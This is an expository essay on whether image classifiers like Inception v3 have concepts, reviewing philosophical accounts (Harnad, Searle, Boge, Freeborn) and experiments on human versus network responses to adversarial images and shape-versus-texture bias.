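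Inception v3 resembles the first stage quite closely but has nothing like the second. ImageNet has one label for zebras and another for sorrels, which are reddish-brown horses. The classifier could not have learned the zebra label from a description such as "a horse with stripes", because it can't take descriptions as input, so it needed hundreds of photographs of zebras.

The instances of some concepts also seem to have no look or sound in common. Instances of justice, for example, don't resemble one another the way zebras do. Harnad expected that people build such concepts out of simpler ones that do connect with the senses, but nobody has shown in detail how to build "justice" this way.

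### What changes when the input is a picture

Most written words have an arbitrary connection with what they stand for. A photograph of a turtle is different, because light from the turtle determines the pixel values. They carry information about its outline and markings whether or not anyone has agreed on a code. A classifier's input is therefore connected to the things it labels, whereas a program that has only a dictionary can only relate words to other words.

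This doesn't defeat Searle's argument. A clerk who knew nothing about the project could do Inception v3's arithmetic by hand. By Szegedy and colleagues' count, each picture takes about five billion multiplications, so at one a second he would need roughly 160 years. He would then report an index number without knowing that the picture showed a turtle. Harnad replied to this kind of case that the clerk has taken over only the calculation. He can't do the camera's work by following rules, because turning light into numbers is a physical process, and a system that includes the camera does more than run a program. But it would be odd if adding a camera to a clerk produced understanding. The better point for Harnad is that the camera makes the numbers depend on turtles, which is necessary for understanding and missing from Searle's original room.

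People still have to supply the names that go with the output's index numbers. Pictures also don't remove the problem of error, because they link the output to shells and invisible patterns as well as to turtles.

### Boge's proxies

Boge thinks deep networks have what he calls functional concept proxies, which can stand in for concepts on some tasks but are not concepts themselves. Similarly, a person who votes for an absent colleague at a meeting doesn't take over the rest of the colleague's job. An internal state of a network is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role as the concept in all those tasks but doesn't in at least one task outside the set.

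One example is a network that learned to predict the position of a swinging pendulum. It had to compress information about the earlier positions into three internal units. After training, one unit tracked the pendulum's damping and another tracked its spring constant. These are the two quantities physicists would use, and no one had supplied them. The third unit was hardly active. For this task, the units do what a physicist's concepts would do, but nothing connects them with friction or springs.

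Boge finds evidence of a causal role in a 2018 study by David Bau and others on image-generating networks. When the researchers switched off units associated with trees, the trees disappeared from the pictures. Boge compares this with Alzheimer's disease, in which a patient who has lost a concept tends to fail at naming, sorting and defining tasks that involve it. But other units produced vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges, and switching those units off improved the pictures. A person learning what bedrooms look like would never connect beds with smudges. Boge infers that the network had learned only which pixels go together.

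This inference is weaker than it looks. A dripping brush doesn't show that a painter has a confused idea of beds. The researchers got better pictures by removing the units that caused the smudges, so the smudges may have come from a fault in how the network draws rather than in how it represents bedrooms.

Boge's argument from adversarial examples is more persuasive. He imagines that Alex has seen only perfect circles and correctly calls a yellow ellipse round, but fails when the ellipse is slightly longer and a darker yellow. We would conclude that Alex had only grouped some similar sights together and had no concept of roundness. Networks behave rather like Alex. Boge cites tests with simulated snow in which heavier snowfall was not generally more likely to cause mistakes, although it hid more of the object. A system that represented the object should make more mistakes when less of the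 object is visible.

Boge admits that even a device as simple as an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because its designers built it in. He finds deep networks special because they develop proxies by themselves, sometimes for features that no human concept covers.

Boge's other reason for withholding the word "concept" is that people can keep enriching their concepts. A biology student may begin a course knowing only that epigenetics sounds like genetics, and by the end connect it with diabetes and antibiotics. Training a network to lower a single error does little to encourage such links, and a plain classifier with fixed weights can't form any. Boge expected that systems combining several kinds of input would be stronger candidates for having concepts. Such systems are now common, but they are no longer plain classifiers.

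### Freeborn's degrees of understanding

Freeborn starts from understanding instead of concepts and defines it so that a machine could have some. A system understands a property of its target, such as the shape of a planet's orbit, insofar as it meets four criteria:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property systematically, without memorising cases.
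3. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the model with the target. In a classifier these include the camera and the list of label names.
4. The system can use the model to work out, at least approximately, facts about the property.

The second criterion makes understanding a matter of degree. A model that has found real regularities gives a shorter description of the data than a plain list would. If $L(H)$ is the length of the model's description and $L(D \mid H)$ the length of what is left to say about the data once the model is given, then

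$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

The model should also keep giving the right answer when something irrelevant changes. It understands more if it compresses the data further and stays correct under more of these changes. Compression alone isn't enough, because a model that identifies objects by the backgrounds of photographs also compresses its training data.

One of Freeborn's worked cases is addition with remainders. A network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 110 and 5 give 2. Freeborn trained a small network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had only memorized the training answers. After many more training steps, its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose sharply until it was nearly perfect.

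He then examined the scores that the network gave each possible answer across all pairs, and broke them down into waves. A stored table would need waves of many frequencies. The network's scores were concentrated on a few, which suggests that they depended on the sum of the two numbers and not on the particular pair. Neel Nanda and others had found in a similar network that it treated numbers as turns around a circle. In a simplified version of that method, answer $y$ to the pair $a, b$ gets the score

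$$z_y = \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-y)}{113}\right),$$

where $k$ is a whole number from 1 to 112. For 110 and 5, the answer 2 leaves 113 in the bracket, which is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1. With $k = 1$ the answer 3 scores 0.998, which is uncomfortably close, but adding up waves with several values of $k$ separates the right answer from its neighbours. One short rule then covers every pair.

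The change depended on a penalty for large weights during training. Freeborn reports that without this penalty, such a network keeps memorising indefinitely. He doesn't claim that the network understands arithmetic beyond this one task.

Most networks, in his view, get only part of the way. Training stops pushing once the error is low, so a patchwork of local rules can survive where one general rule would do better. He calls the result fractured understanding. A small change in the input may move it from one patch to another and alter the answer, even if nothing relevant about the object has changed. (Whether the representations inside image networks are fractured in this way is a separate question.)

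Inception v3 clearly does more than memorise, because it labels most new photographs correctly. Its weights do have ample room to store the label of every training photograph, since recording one of a thousand labels takes only about 10 bits. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and others even trained networks to reproduce randomly assigned labels. How much Inception v3 understands then depends on which changes to an image should make no difference. Freeborn says that this is relative to one's interests, and gives background and lighting as examples. Inception v3 still labels images correctly after many such changes, but if new colouring also counts, the printed turtle shows a large gap in its understanding.

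Freeborn's definition is deliberately minimal, and it seems to include very simple devices. The mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature, the scale links it to degrees, and the reading follows. By these criteria, the thermometer appears to understand temperature a little. Brandom would take that as proof that the definition fails to capture understanding. Freeborn can answer that he isn't analysing the everyday word, and that people can still rank far above thermometers on a scale of understanding. He and Boge agree about most of what networks do. They differ over whether tracking a regularity is enough to represent it, or whether a representation must also connect with others that already have meaning.

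The table applies each condition to a plain classifier as it stands after training.

| Condition | Who proposes it | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Groups varied examples of a kind | Buckner, among others | Largely met on ordinary photographs |
| Recombines with other concepts | Evans; Camp | Not met by the labels; internal features combine only to score them |
| Works when the thing is absent | Camp; Shea | Not met |
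| Belongs to a small network of contrasts | Newen and Bartels | Partly met: labels contrast, but on a single list |
| Can be mistaken | Fodor; Millikan; Dretske | Met if training sets the standard; the classifier can't detect the mistake |
| Symbols connect with things through the senses | Harnad | Partly met: pictures supply a link, but labels can't form descriptions |
| Understands through more than running a program | Searle | Not met |
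| Can gain new links and be revised | Boge | Not met once the weights are fixed |
| Has a model that tracks real regularities and supports prediction | Freeborn | Met to a degree, with gaps |

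## Whether people resist altered images, and why

The turtle argument starts from the claim that people still see a turtle when someone changes its colouring. The example is meant to illustrate a general claim about human vision, which researchers have tested since 2018 by showing people altered pictures. They have found that people are slightly sensitive to the alterations that fool networks. How sensitive people are depends on how long they look, which answers they can choose from and which network was used to make the alteration.

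### A glimpse of a picture

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used networks as stand-ins for the human brain, whose connections nobody can read. They designed each alteration to fool ten networks at once, which makes it more likely to fool other networks too. They gave each network a first layer that blurs pictures more towards the edges, as the eye does, so that the alterations wouldn't depend on detail people can't see. They changed each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, enough to be visible.

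The 38 participants judged whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. People make mistakes even on ordinary photographs when they have so little time, so a small extra effect can show up in their scores. Some photographs were unaltered, and others were altered to favour the wrong answer. As a control, the researchers turned some alterations upside down before adding them, which degrades a picture about as much but hardly ever changes a network's answer.

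Each of the 91 cases is one participant's results on one pair of categories. In 69 of them, the participant was less accurate on the altered photographs than on the plain ones. In 61, the participant did worse when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down. We would expect only about 45 such cases if the alterations lowered accuracy just by making the pictures worse.

In another test, neither of the answers offered was correct. For example, participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of categories, they chose the targeted label more often than expected by chance. This bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones.

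*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the alterations in its first experiment raised people's error rate by between 4 and 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down control. That experiment has the same design and numbers of participants as the one by Elsayed and colleagues, and probably uses the same data. Some of the effect remained when people could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked. They were wrong on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that alterations this strong may simply hide parts of the picture that people need.

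### Two copies side by side

They therefore ran three more experiments with weaker alterations, of between 2 and 16 steps, and no time limit. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, altered in different ways. In one experiment, with 389 people, one copy might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants had to say which looked more like a cat. The photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, so its obvious content gave no reason to prefer either copy.

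People picked the copy the networks favoured an estimated 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The bias was equally large in an experiment with 396 people, where the second copy had the same alteration flipped left to right. It was 3 to 5 points when another 389 people compared two copies of, for example, a cat photograph, one altered to make networks more likely to label it a cat and the other to make them less likely. In all three experiments, stronger alterations produced a larger bias.

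A bias of six points means 56 choices out of 100 instead of the 50 expected from guessing, and people could make those choices without mistaking the photograph for a cat. Still, the result qualifies the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on patterns people can't see, because people seem to pick up some of these patterns faintly. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an altered picture as containing a main signal from the original photograph and a subordinate one from the alteration. The subordinate signal can decide a network's answer, but it affects a person's answer mostly when the main signal doesn't help them choose.

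### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out which wrong label a network gave. They recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of these, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some images and asked them to guess those answers. Some images were altered photographs or digits. Others were abstract patterns produced by a computer search for images that a network would label confidently, such as a golden blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". One experiment showed turtles and other objects from the makers of the printed turtle, each from three angles. Participants chose between the network's label and one taken from another of the objects.

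Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants matched the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average participant matched the network.

| Images | Choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
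| Abstract patterns | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | Eight images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs altered in one corner | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
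| Altered three-dimensional objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone counted participants as agreeing with the network if they had at least two matches in 48 pictures, and they also counted half of those with exactly one match. If participants had guessed at random, 26% would have had two or more matches and 37% would have had exactly one, so about 45% would have counted as agreeing. None of the 335 participants matched the network on at least half of the pictures.

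Dujmović and colleagues then tested what people's guesses were based on. One of the abstract patterns is a glowing orange curve that the network confidently labelled "volcano". That label is easy to pick if the alternatives are random, but much harder to pick if they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have glowing orange curves. With ten patterns and four labels for each, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random and 28.5% when the wrong labels were chosen to suit the pattern too. Chance was 25%. This suggests that people mostly used colour and rough shape to rule out labels.

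Agreement also depended on which pattern represented a label, and it could drop below chance when Dujmović and colleagues swapped in other patterns that the network labeled the same way. It stayed low and uneven even for images that fooled several networks, although Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target label when an alteration is visible and works across many networks.

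A small effect remains despite the criticism. Participants who saw the altered three-dimensional objects chose between two wrong labels and picked the network's label about 60% of the time, so the colouring probably does contain a faint hint of the category the network chose. But the experiment can't show whether anyone stopped seeing a turtle, because nobody could answer "turtle".

Zhou and Firestone don't think their participants were deceived. They distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and people don't mistake a rubber duck for a real duck. A classifier can't make this distinction, and when it labels a golden blob "bagel", it may be doing much the same as a person who has to choose from the same list.

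This argument is a good defence of the network's answers to abstract patterns, where no label is right. It is weaker for the altered turtle, because anyone asked which ImageNet label it looks *like* would choose a turtle label over "rifle".

### Alterations computed from hardened networks

Elsayed and Veerabadran computed their alterations mainly with ordinary networks. In 2023 Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks. Small alterations computed with ordinary networks hardly affected which categories people reported. Equally small alterations computed with adversarially trained networks often changed people's answers, and could steer them towards a category the researchers had chosen. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists this among several findings that adversarially trained networks resemble biological vision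 more closely than ordinary networks do.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the turtle argument. If people resisted altered images because they know what kind of thing they are looking at, the network used to make an alteration should matter little. Instead, it seems that people resist most alterations of a given size but not all, and that ordinary networks are poor tools for finding the ones that affect people.

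Experiments on monkeys come closer to attacking a brain directly. In 2022 Chong Guo and others, including DiCarlo, recorded the activity of single neurons in monkeys' visual cortex and searched for small alterations to images that would change it. They found the neurons about as sensitive as the units of adversarially trained networks. A monkey may still be harder to fool than such a network, because its choices depend on many neurons, and an alteration that disturbs one may leave most of the others unaffected. The result suggests that recognition can be stable even when individual neurons' responses are not, and that if primates are hard to fool, the reason may be how the brain combines signals from many neurons.

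### How many pictures a network would call a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that networks are easy to fool because they accept far too many pictures as members of each category. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category $c$ as the set of all possible pictures to which it gives that label with high confidence:

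$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in a picture, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample the set, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the picture to raise the label's probability until it passes 0.9. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread out in, using the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ along the directions in which the samples vary independently:

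$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates.

The set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to a category had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for the dataset's own photographs of a category. On ImageNet, the network's set had more than 130,000 dimensions and the photographs had about 20. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that a network accepts exponentially more pictures as cats than people do.

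They use distance to connect this to adversarial examples. In a simplified model, each dimension the set lacks adds about one sixth, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, to its squared distance from a random picture. A 20-dimensional set of cats would then be at a squared distance of about 509 from a random picture, almost as far as another random picture, at 512. If the set extends in all 3,072 dimensions, the distance falls to about 50. Every picture, including any photograph of a dog, would then have a nearby picture that the network labels a cat.

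The theory predicts that networks with smaller sets are harder to fool, and this held across 18 networks. The most robust had sets of about 250 dimensions. A few samples from their smallest sets looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but nearly all the others looked like noise.

The comparison with people is weaker, because Salvatore and colleagues showed no pictures to anyone. They sampled the network's cats by starting from noise, but used ordinary photographs to represent what people call cats. People would also accept cartoon cats, cats in odd colours and cats behind a layer of static, none of which are in the collection. If the researchers had sampled the network's set from photographs it labels correctly, its dimension would presumably have been low too. People wouldn't call the noise samples cats, so there is a gap, but these figures don't measure its size. The comparison among the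 18 networks avoids this problem because the researchers sampled them all in the same way, but it can't show that a large set makes a network easy to fool.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, showed such pictures to only five people. He altered CIFAR-10 photographs heavily while making sure that a network still labelled them correctly. At the strongest setting the network was right every time, by design, but only one of the people's 12 answers (8%) was correct, and 83% were "cannot tell". People did about equally badly on pictures with the same amount of random noise, so their failure needs no special explanation. The network's success is more revealing, because a label it gives with near-total confidence may depend on nothing a person could recognise. A network hardened by adversarial training was just as confident about pictures of this kind.

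### Pictures that divide hardened networks

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tests whether hardened networks categorize images as people do. The researchers used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two hardened ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, such as one that the first labelled "lion" and the second "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture. The paper reports that the four classifiers matched individual people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched those answers at least 85.0% of the time.

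Each time two classifiers disagreed, a person had to side with one against the other, so the average agreement across all four had to be 50%. The figures near 50% are therefore weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other hardened classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the classifiers that were harder to fool agreed with people no more often. Adversarial training only constrains a network's answers to pictures very close to its training photographs, so it does little to shape its answers to the strange pictures further away.

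Networks and people also differ on pictures not designed to fool a network. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed an existing collection of photographs with ordinary distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast. Amounts of blur and noise can't be compared directly, so they rated each distortion by how much it lowered human accuracy. They then checked whether networks and people get the same pictures wrong. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures by chance, so they counted only agreement beyond the level expected by chance.

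Under almost every distortion, one person's mistakes predicted another person's better than any network's did. CLIP and similar networks came closest to people overall. Convolutional networks made fairly human mistakes under mild distortion but not under severe distortion. The human data are limited, with only four people per condition, but the gap appears across many kinds of distortion.

### What the human advantage consists of

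Elsayed and colleagues provide the most direct measure of the advantage, because they also tested their altered pictures on two networks they hadn't used to make them. The alterations fooled these networks between 57% and 89% of the time, even though one had gone through adversarial training. The same kind of alteration lowered people's accuracy by only 4 to 9 points, even though they saw each picture only briefly. So alterations computed from networks fool people far less than they fool other networks. No one knows how people would do against alterations computed from their own brains, but the work by Gaziv and Guo suggests that they would do worse.

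Zhou and Firestone point out that some well-known alterations are too small to change any value that a screen displays. These alterations can't mislead people, even when the object is new to them, because they never reach the eye. This part of people's advantage therefore has nothing to do with recognition. The explanation doesn't apply to the turtle, whose altered colouring is visible.

Viewing time accounts for another part of people's resistance. Elsayed and colleagues note that the visual cortex has many more connections from later stages back to earlier ones than it has forward connections, while the networks they used have only forward connections. A brief glimpse gives the backward connections little time to work, which may be why it makes people easier to fool. These connections could bring in what a person knows about turtles, but they could equally help to complete an outline or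 separate an object from its background, which would work for any solid object. Elsayed and colleagues also allow that people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to alterations that nobody has found yet.

None of these experiments varied what the participants knew. The categories were familiar ones such as cats, snakes and broccoli, so everyone had a good idea of both how the things look and what they are. Separating these two kinds of knowledge would require objects nobody has seen before. One group could learn what the objects are for and how they work, while another saw them just as often without any explanation. Both groups would then try to recognise the objects with altered surfaces. If knowing what an object is helps people recognise it despite the changes, the first group should do better. If the two groups did equally well, the explanation would be something more basic,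 such as the ability to see a shape despite the markings on it.

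## Whether networks recognise objects by shape or by surface

Only the printed turtle's colouring had changed, so the label "rifle" suggests that Inception v3 relied on surface rather than shape. Researchers have tested this idea on many networks since 2018, and their conclusions have changed, partly because "shape" can mean two different things.

Texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur, scales or wood grain. Local shape is the form of a small part, such as the curve of a claw. Configuration is how the parts fit together. Cutting up a photograph of a turtle and shuffling the pieces preserves the texture and much of the local shape but destroys the configuration.

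### Silhouettes, glass animals and jagged edges

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested AlexNet and a deeper network, VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. They first filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball and a camel with zebra stripes. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape in five cases and the surface in four, but usually matched neither. On average, it ranked the shape's label 209th out of 1,000. It ranked the shape's label above the surface's for 14 of the 20 human-made objects, but for only three of the 20 animals.

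The networks did no better when the surface was merely unusual. VGG-19 had the right label among its first five guesses for two of 20 glass figurines, and its first guess for a glass polar bear was "can opener". It got only two of 40 outline drawings right, but 20 of 40 black silhouettes. It could therefore make some use of an object's outline.

Baker and colleagues suspected that VGG-19 was using fragments of the contour. They took six silhouettes that it had recognised and made two versions of each, one with the parts rearranged and one with the overall shape kept but the edges made saw-toothed. VGG-19's top five labels included the right one for five of the six rearranged silhouettes but for none of the saw-toothed ones, which it often labelled as curly-haired dogs. People who saw the silhouettes for one second correctly named 23% of the rearranged ones and 92% of the saw-toothed ones.

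Six pictures is a small sample, and the network got five guesses where people had one. But the extra guesses can't explain why the network did worse on the pictures people found easy. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, still concludes that such networks use local contours and seem to have no access to global shape. It also says that the networks relied on texture when texture and shape conflicted, which overstates a result of four against five.

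### The cat with elephant skin

The best-known evidence that networks recognise objects by texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

They made them by style transfer, which uses a trained network to separate the two ingredients. Let $F_{ik}$ be the output of a layer's filter $i$ at position $k$. For every pair of filters, the program computes

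$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

This number is high when two filters respond strongly in the same places. Because it sums over all positions, it records which features occur together but not where, so it is a fair description of a texture. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the activity it produces in a deep layer resembles that of the cat photograph and its values of $G$ resemble those of the elephant skin.

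Geirhos and colleagues paired shapes and textures from 16 categories, making five pictures for each pairing, or 1,280 in all. They left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either ingredient:

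$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Suppose a network gives the shape's category for 240 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture's for 560 and something else for the other 400. Its shape bias is 240/800, or 30%, because the 400 answers that match neither don't count.

When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture in an image, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. This figure, the shape bias, was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and 31.2% for GoogLeNet, the first Inception network. Another group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shapes and report the textures. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81% after it was trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so the networks' preference for texture comes more from their training data than from their design.

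Networks might neglect configuration partly because ImageNet hardly requires it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a BagNet, a modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of up to 33 by 33 pixels and can't relate distant patches to each other. It had the right label in its top five for 86.4% of ordinary photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. This result shows that a network can do without configuration, but it doesn't show that the network relies on texture, because a patch of that size can contain an eye or a claw as well as fur.

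### Problems with the test

For several years researchers treated the texture bias as more or less established. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the test behind it. The transferred textures also carry colour and bits of contour. They cover the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased their choices towards shape.

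The second objection has experimental support. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the background texture and left the object as it was. This raised the measured shape bias of a wide range of networks by about as much as training on repainted photographs had, even though the networks were unchanged.

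There is also a question about how well people can identify what is in the pictures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in a sample of them. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is how often two people give the same answer and $P_e$ is how often they would do so by chance. Complete agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people used all 16 categories equally often, chance agreement would be 1/16, and a kappa of 0.29 would mean that two people named the same texture only about a third of the time.

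This weakens the comparison between people and networks. People may have chosen the cat over the elephant partly because they couldn't tell that the skin was an elephant's. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

The formula for shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gave 24 shape answers, 56 texture answers and 1,120 others would score 30%, although it recognised almost nothing. This problem occurs in practice. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, when free to use all thousand labels, named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

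### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore did not mix categories. They took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories, weakened one feature in each and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid of pieces about 75 pixels wide and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written names.

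The first column of numbers below gives accuracy on the unaltered photographs. The other columns give the percentage of that accuracy left after each change, so a low number means the change greatly reduced accuracy.

| Observer | Accuracy, unaltered | Kept, 3 × 3 shuffle | Kept, 6 × 6 shuffle | Kept, texture smoothed | Kept, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
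| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.0% | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 93.6% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 was right on about 26% of the photographs after the finer shuffle and 76% after smoothing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

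I think the second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The finer shuffle damages local shape, but it also scrambles the whole more thoroughly than the coarse one, so the column can't be used to separate the two effects. The changes also differ in strength. On ImageNet photographs, the researchers found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas the finer shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Part of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6% could reflect how much of each feature they removed.

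Comparisons within a column are safer, because every observer saw the same change. The finer shuffle reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than people's, but it reduced CLIP's by almost exactly as much as people's. Smoothing the texture also reduced the basic network's accuracy by about a fifth, while people lost very little, so the network's accuracy does depend partly on texture.

How much a network relies on shape or surface depends on the subject of its training images. The same ResNet-50 design relied more on texture when trained on satellite images and more on colour when trained on medical ones. The reliance on texture makes sense, since a ploughed field, for example, has no characteristic outline.

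### Cleaner pictures

Kim and colleagues kept the aim of the original test but replaced its pictures. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They collected 300 images for each and processed them to isolate the shape or the texture. Kappa rose to 0.98 for shapes and 0.80 for textures. Convolutional networks also did much better on the new pictures, naming 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

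They also changed the scoring, so that it takes account of where the right label comes among all thousand. If the right label comes first for one picture, second for another and fourth for a third, the score is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.58.$$

A network gets one such score for shape and another for texture, and its texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two, so 0.5 means no preference. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones. Versions of CLIP and of DINOv2, a network that learns from photographs without labels or captions, preferred shape. Among networks of the same design, those that made better use of both features tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

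Kim and colleagues judged their test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, which is weak support for a new measure. The agreement among people is better evidence that the new pictures are an improvement. But Kim and colleagues picked categories with a distinctive shape or texture, so the test shows what networks can use when one feature is enough and is less informative about how they recognise an animal that has both. The test also counts both the outline of the whole object and the details of its parts as shape, so a high shape score could come from either.

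### The same pieces, a different animal

People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the photographs were cut into a 3 by 3 grid and the pieces shuffled, presumably because an elephant's trunk is recognisable anywhere in the picture. To test whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts, researchers need pictures that can't be identified from the pieces alone.

Doshi and colleagues made 72 pairs of such pictures, using nine kinds of animal. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. An image generator produced them by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, it calculated one correction to make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another to make the second look more like an elephant, then combined the two.

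A network scores only if it labels both pictures in a pair correctly. A network that didn't use the arrangement would give both pictures the same label and get at most one right. Guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81.

| Network | What it learned from | Pairs with both animals right |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Images with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP (G/14) | Images with text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2 (B/14) | Images alone | 61.1% |
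| Supervised ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 16.7% |
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | Labelled images | 5.5% |

The best of the 86 networks scored close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. The BagNet's low score rules out the shortcut of recognising the animals from the small patterns that form where two pieces meet.

The first four networks in the table are vision transformers, which divide a picture into small squares and let each square draw on information from any other. DINOv2's score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues restricted its middle layers so that each square could use only its near neighbours, but hardly changed when each could use only more distant squares. The ability to link distant parts isn't enough to ensure a high score, though. SigLIP and the supervised transformer share a basic design and are about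 equally accurate on ImageNet, yet one scored more than three times as high as the other.

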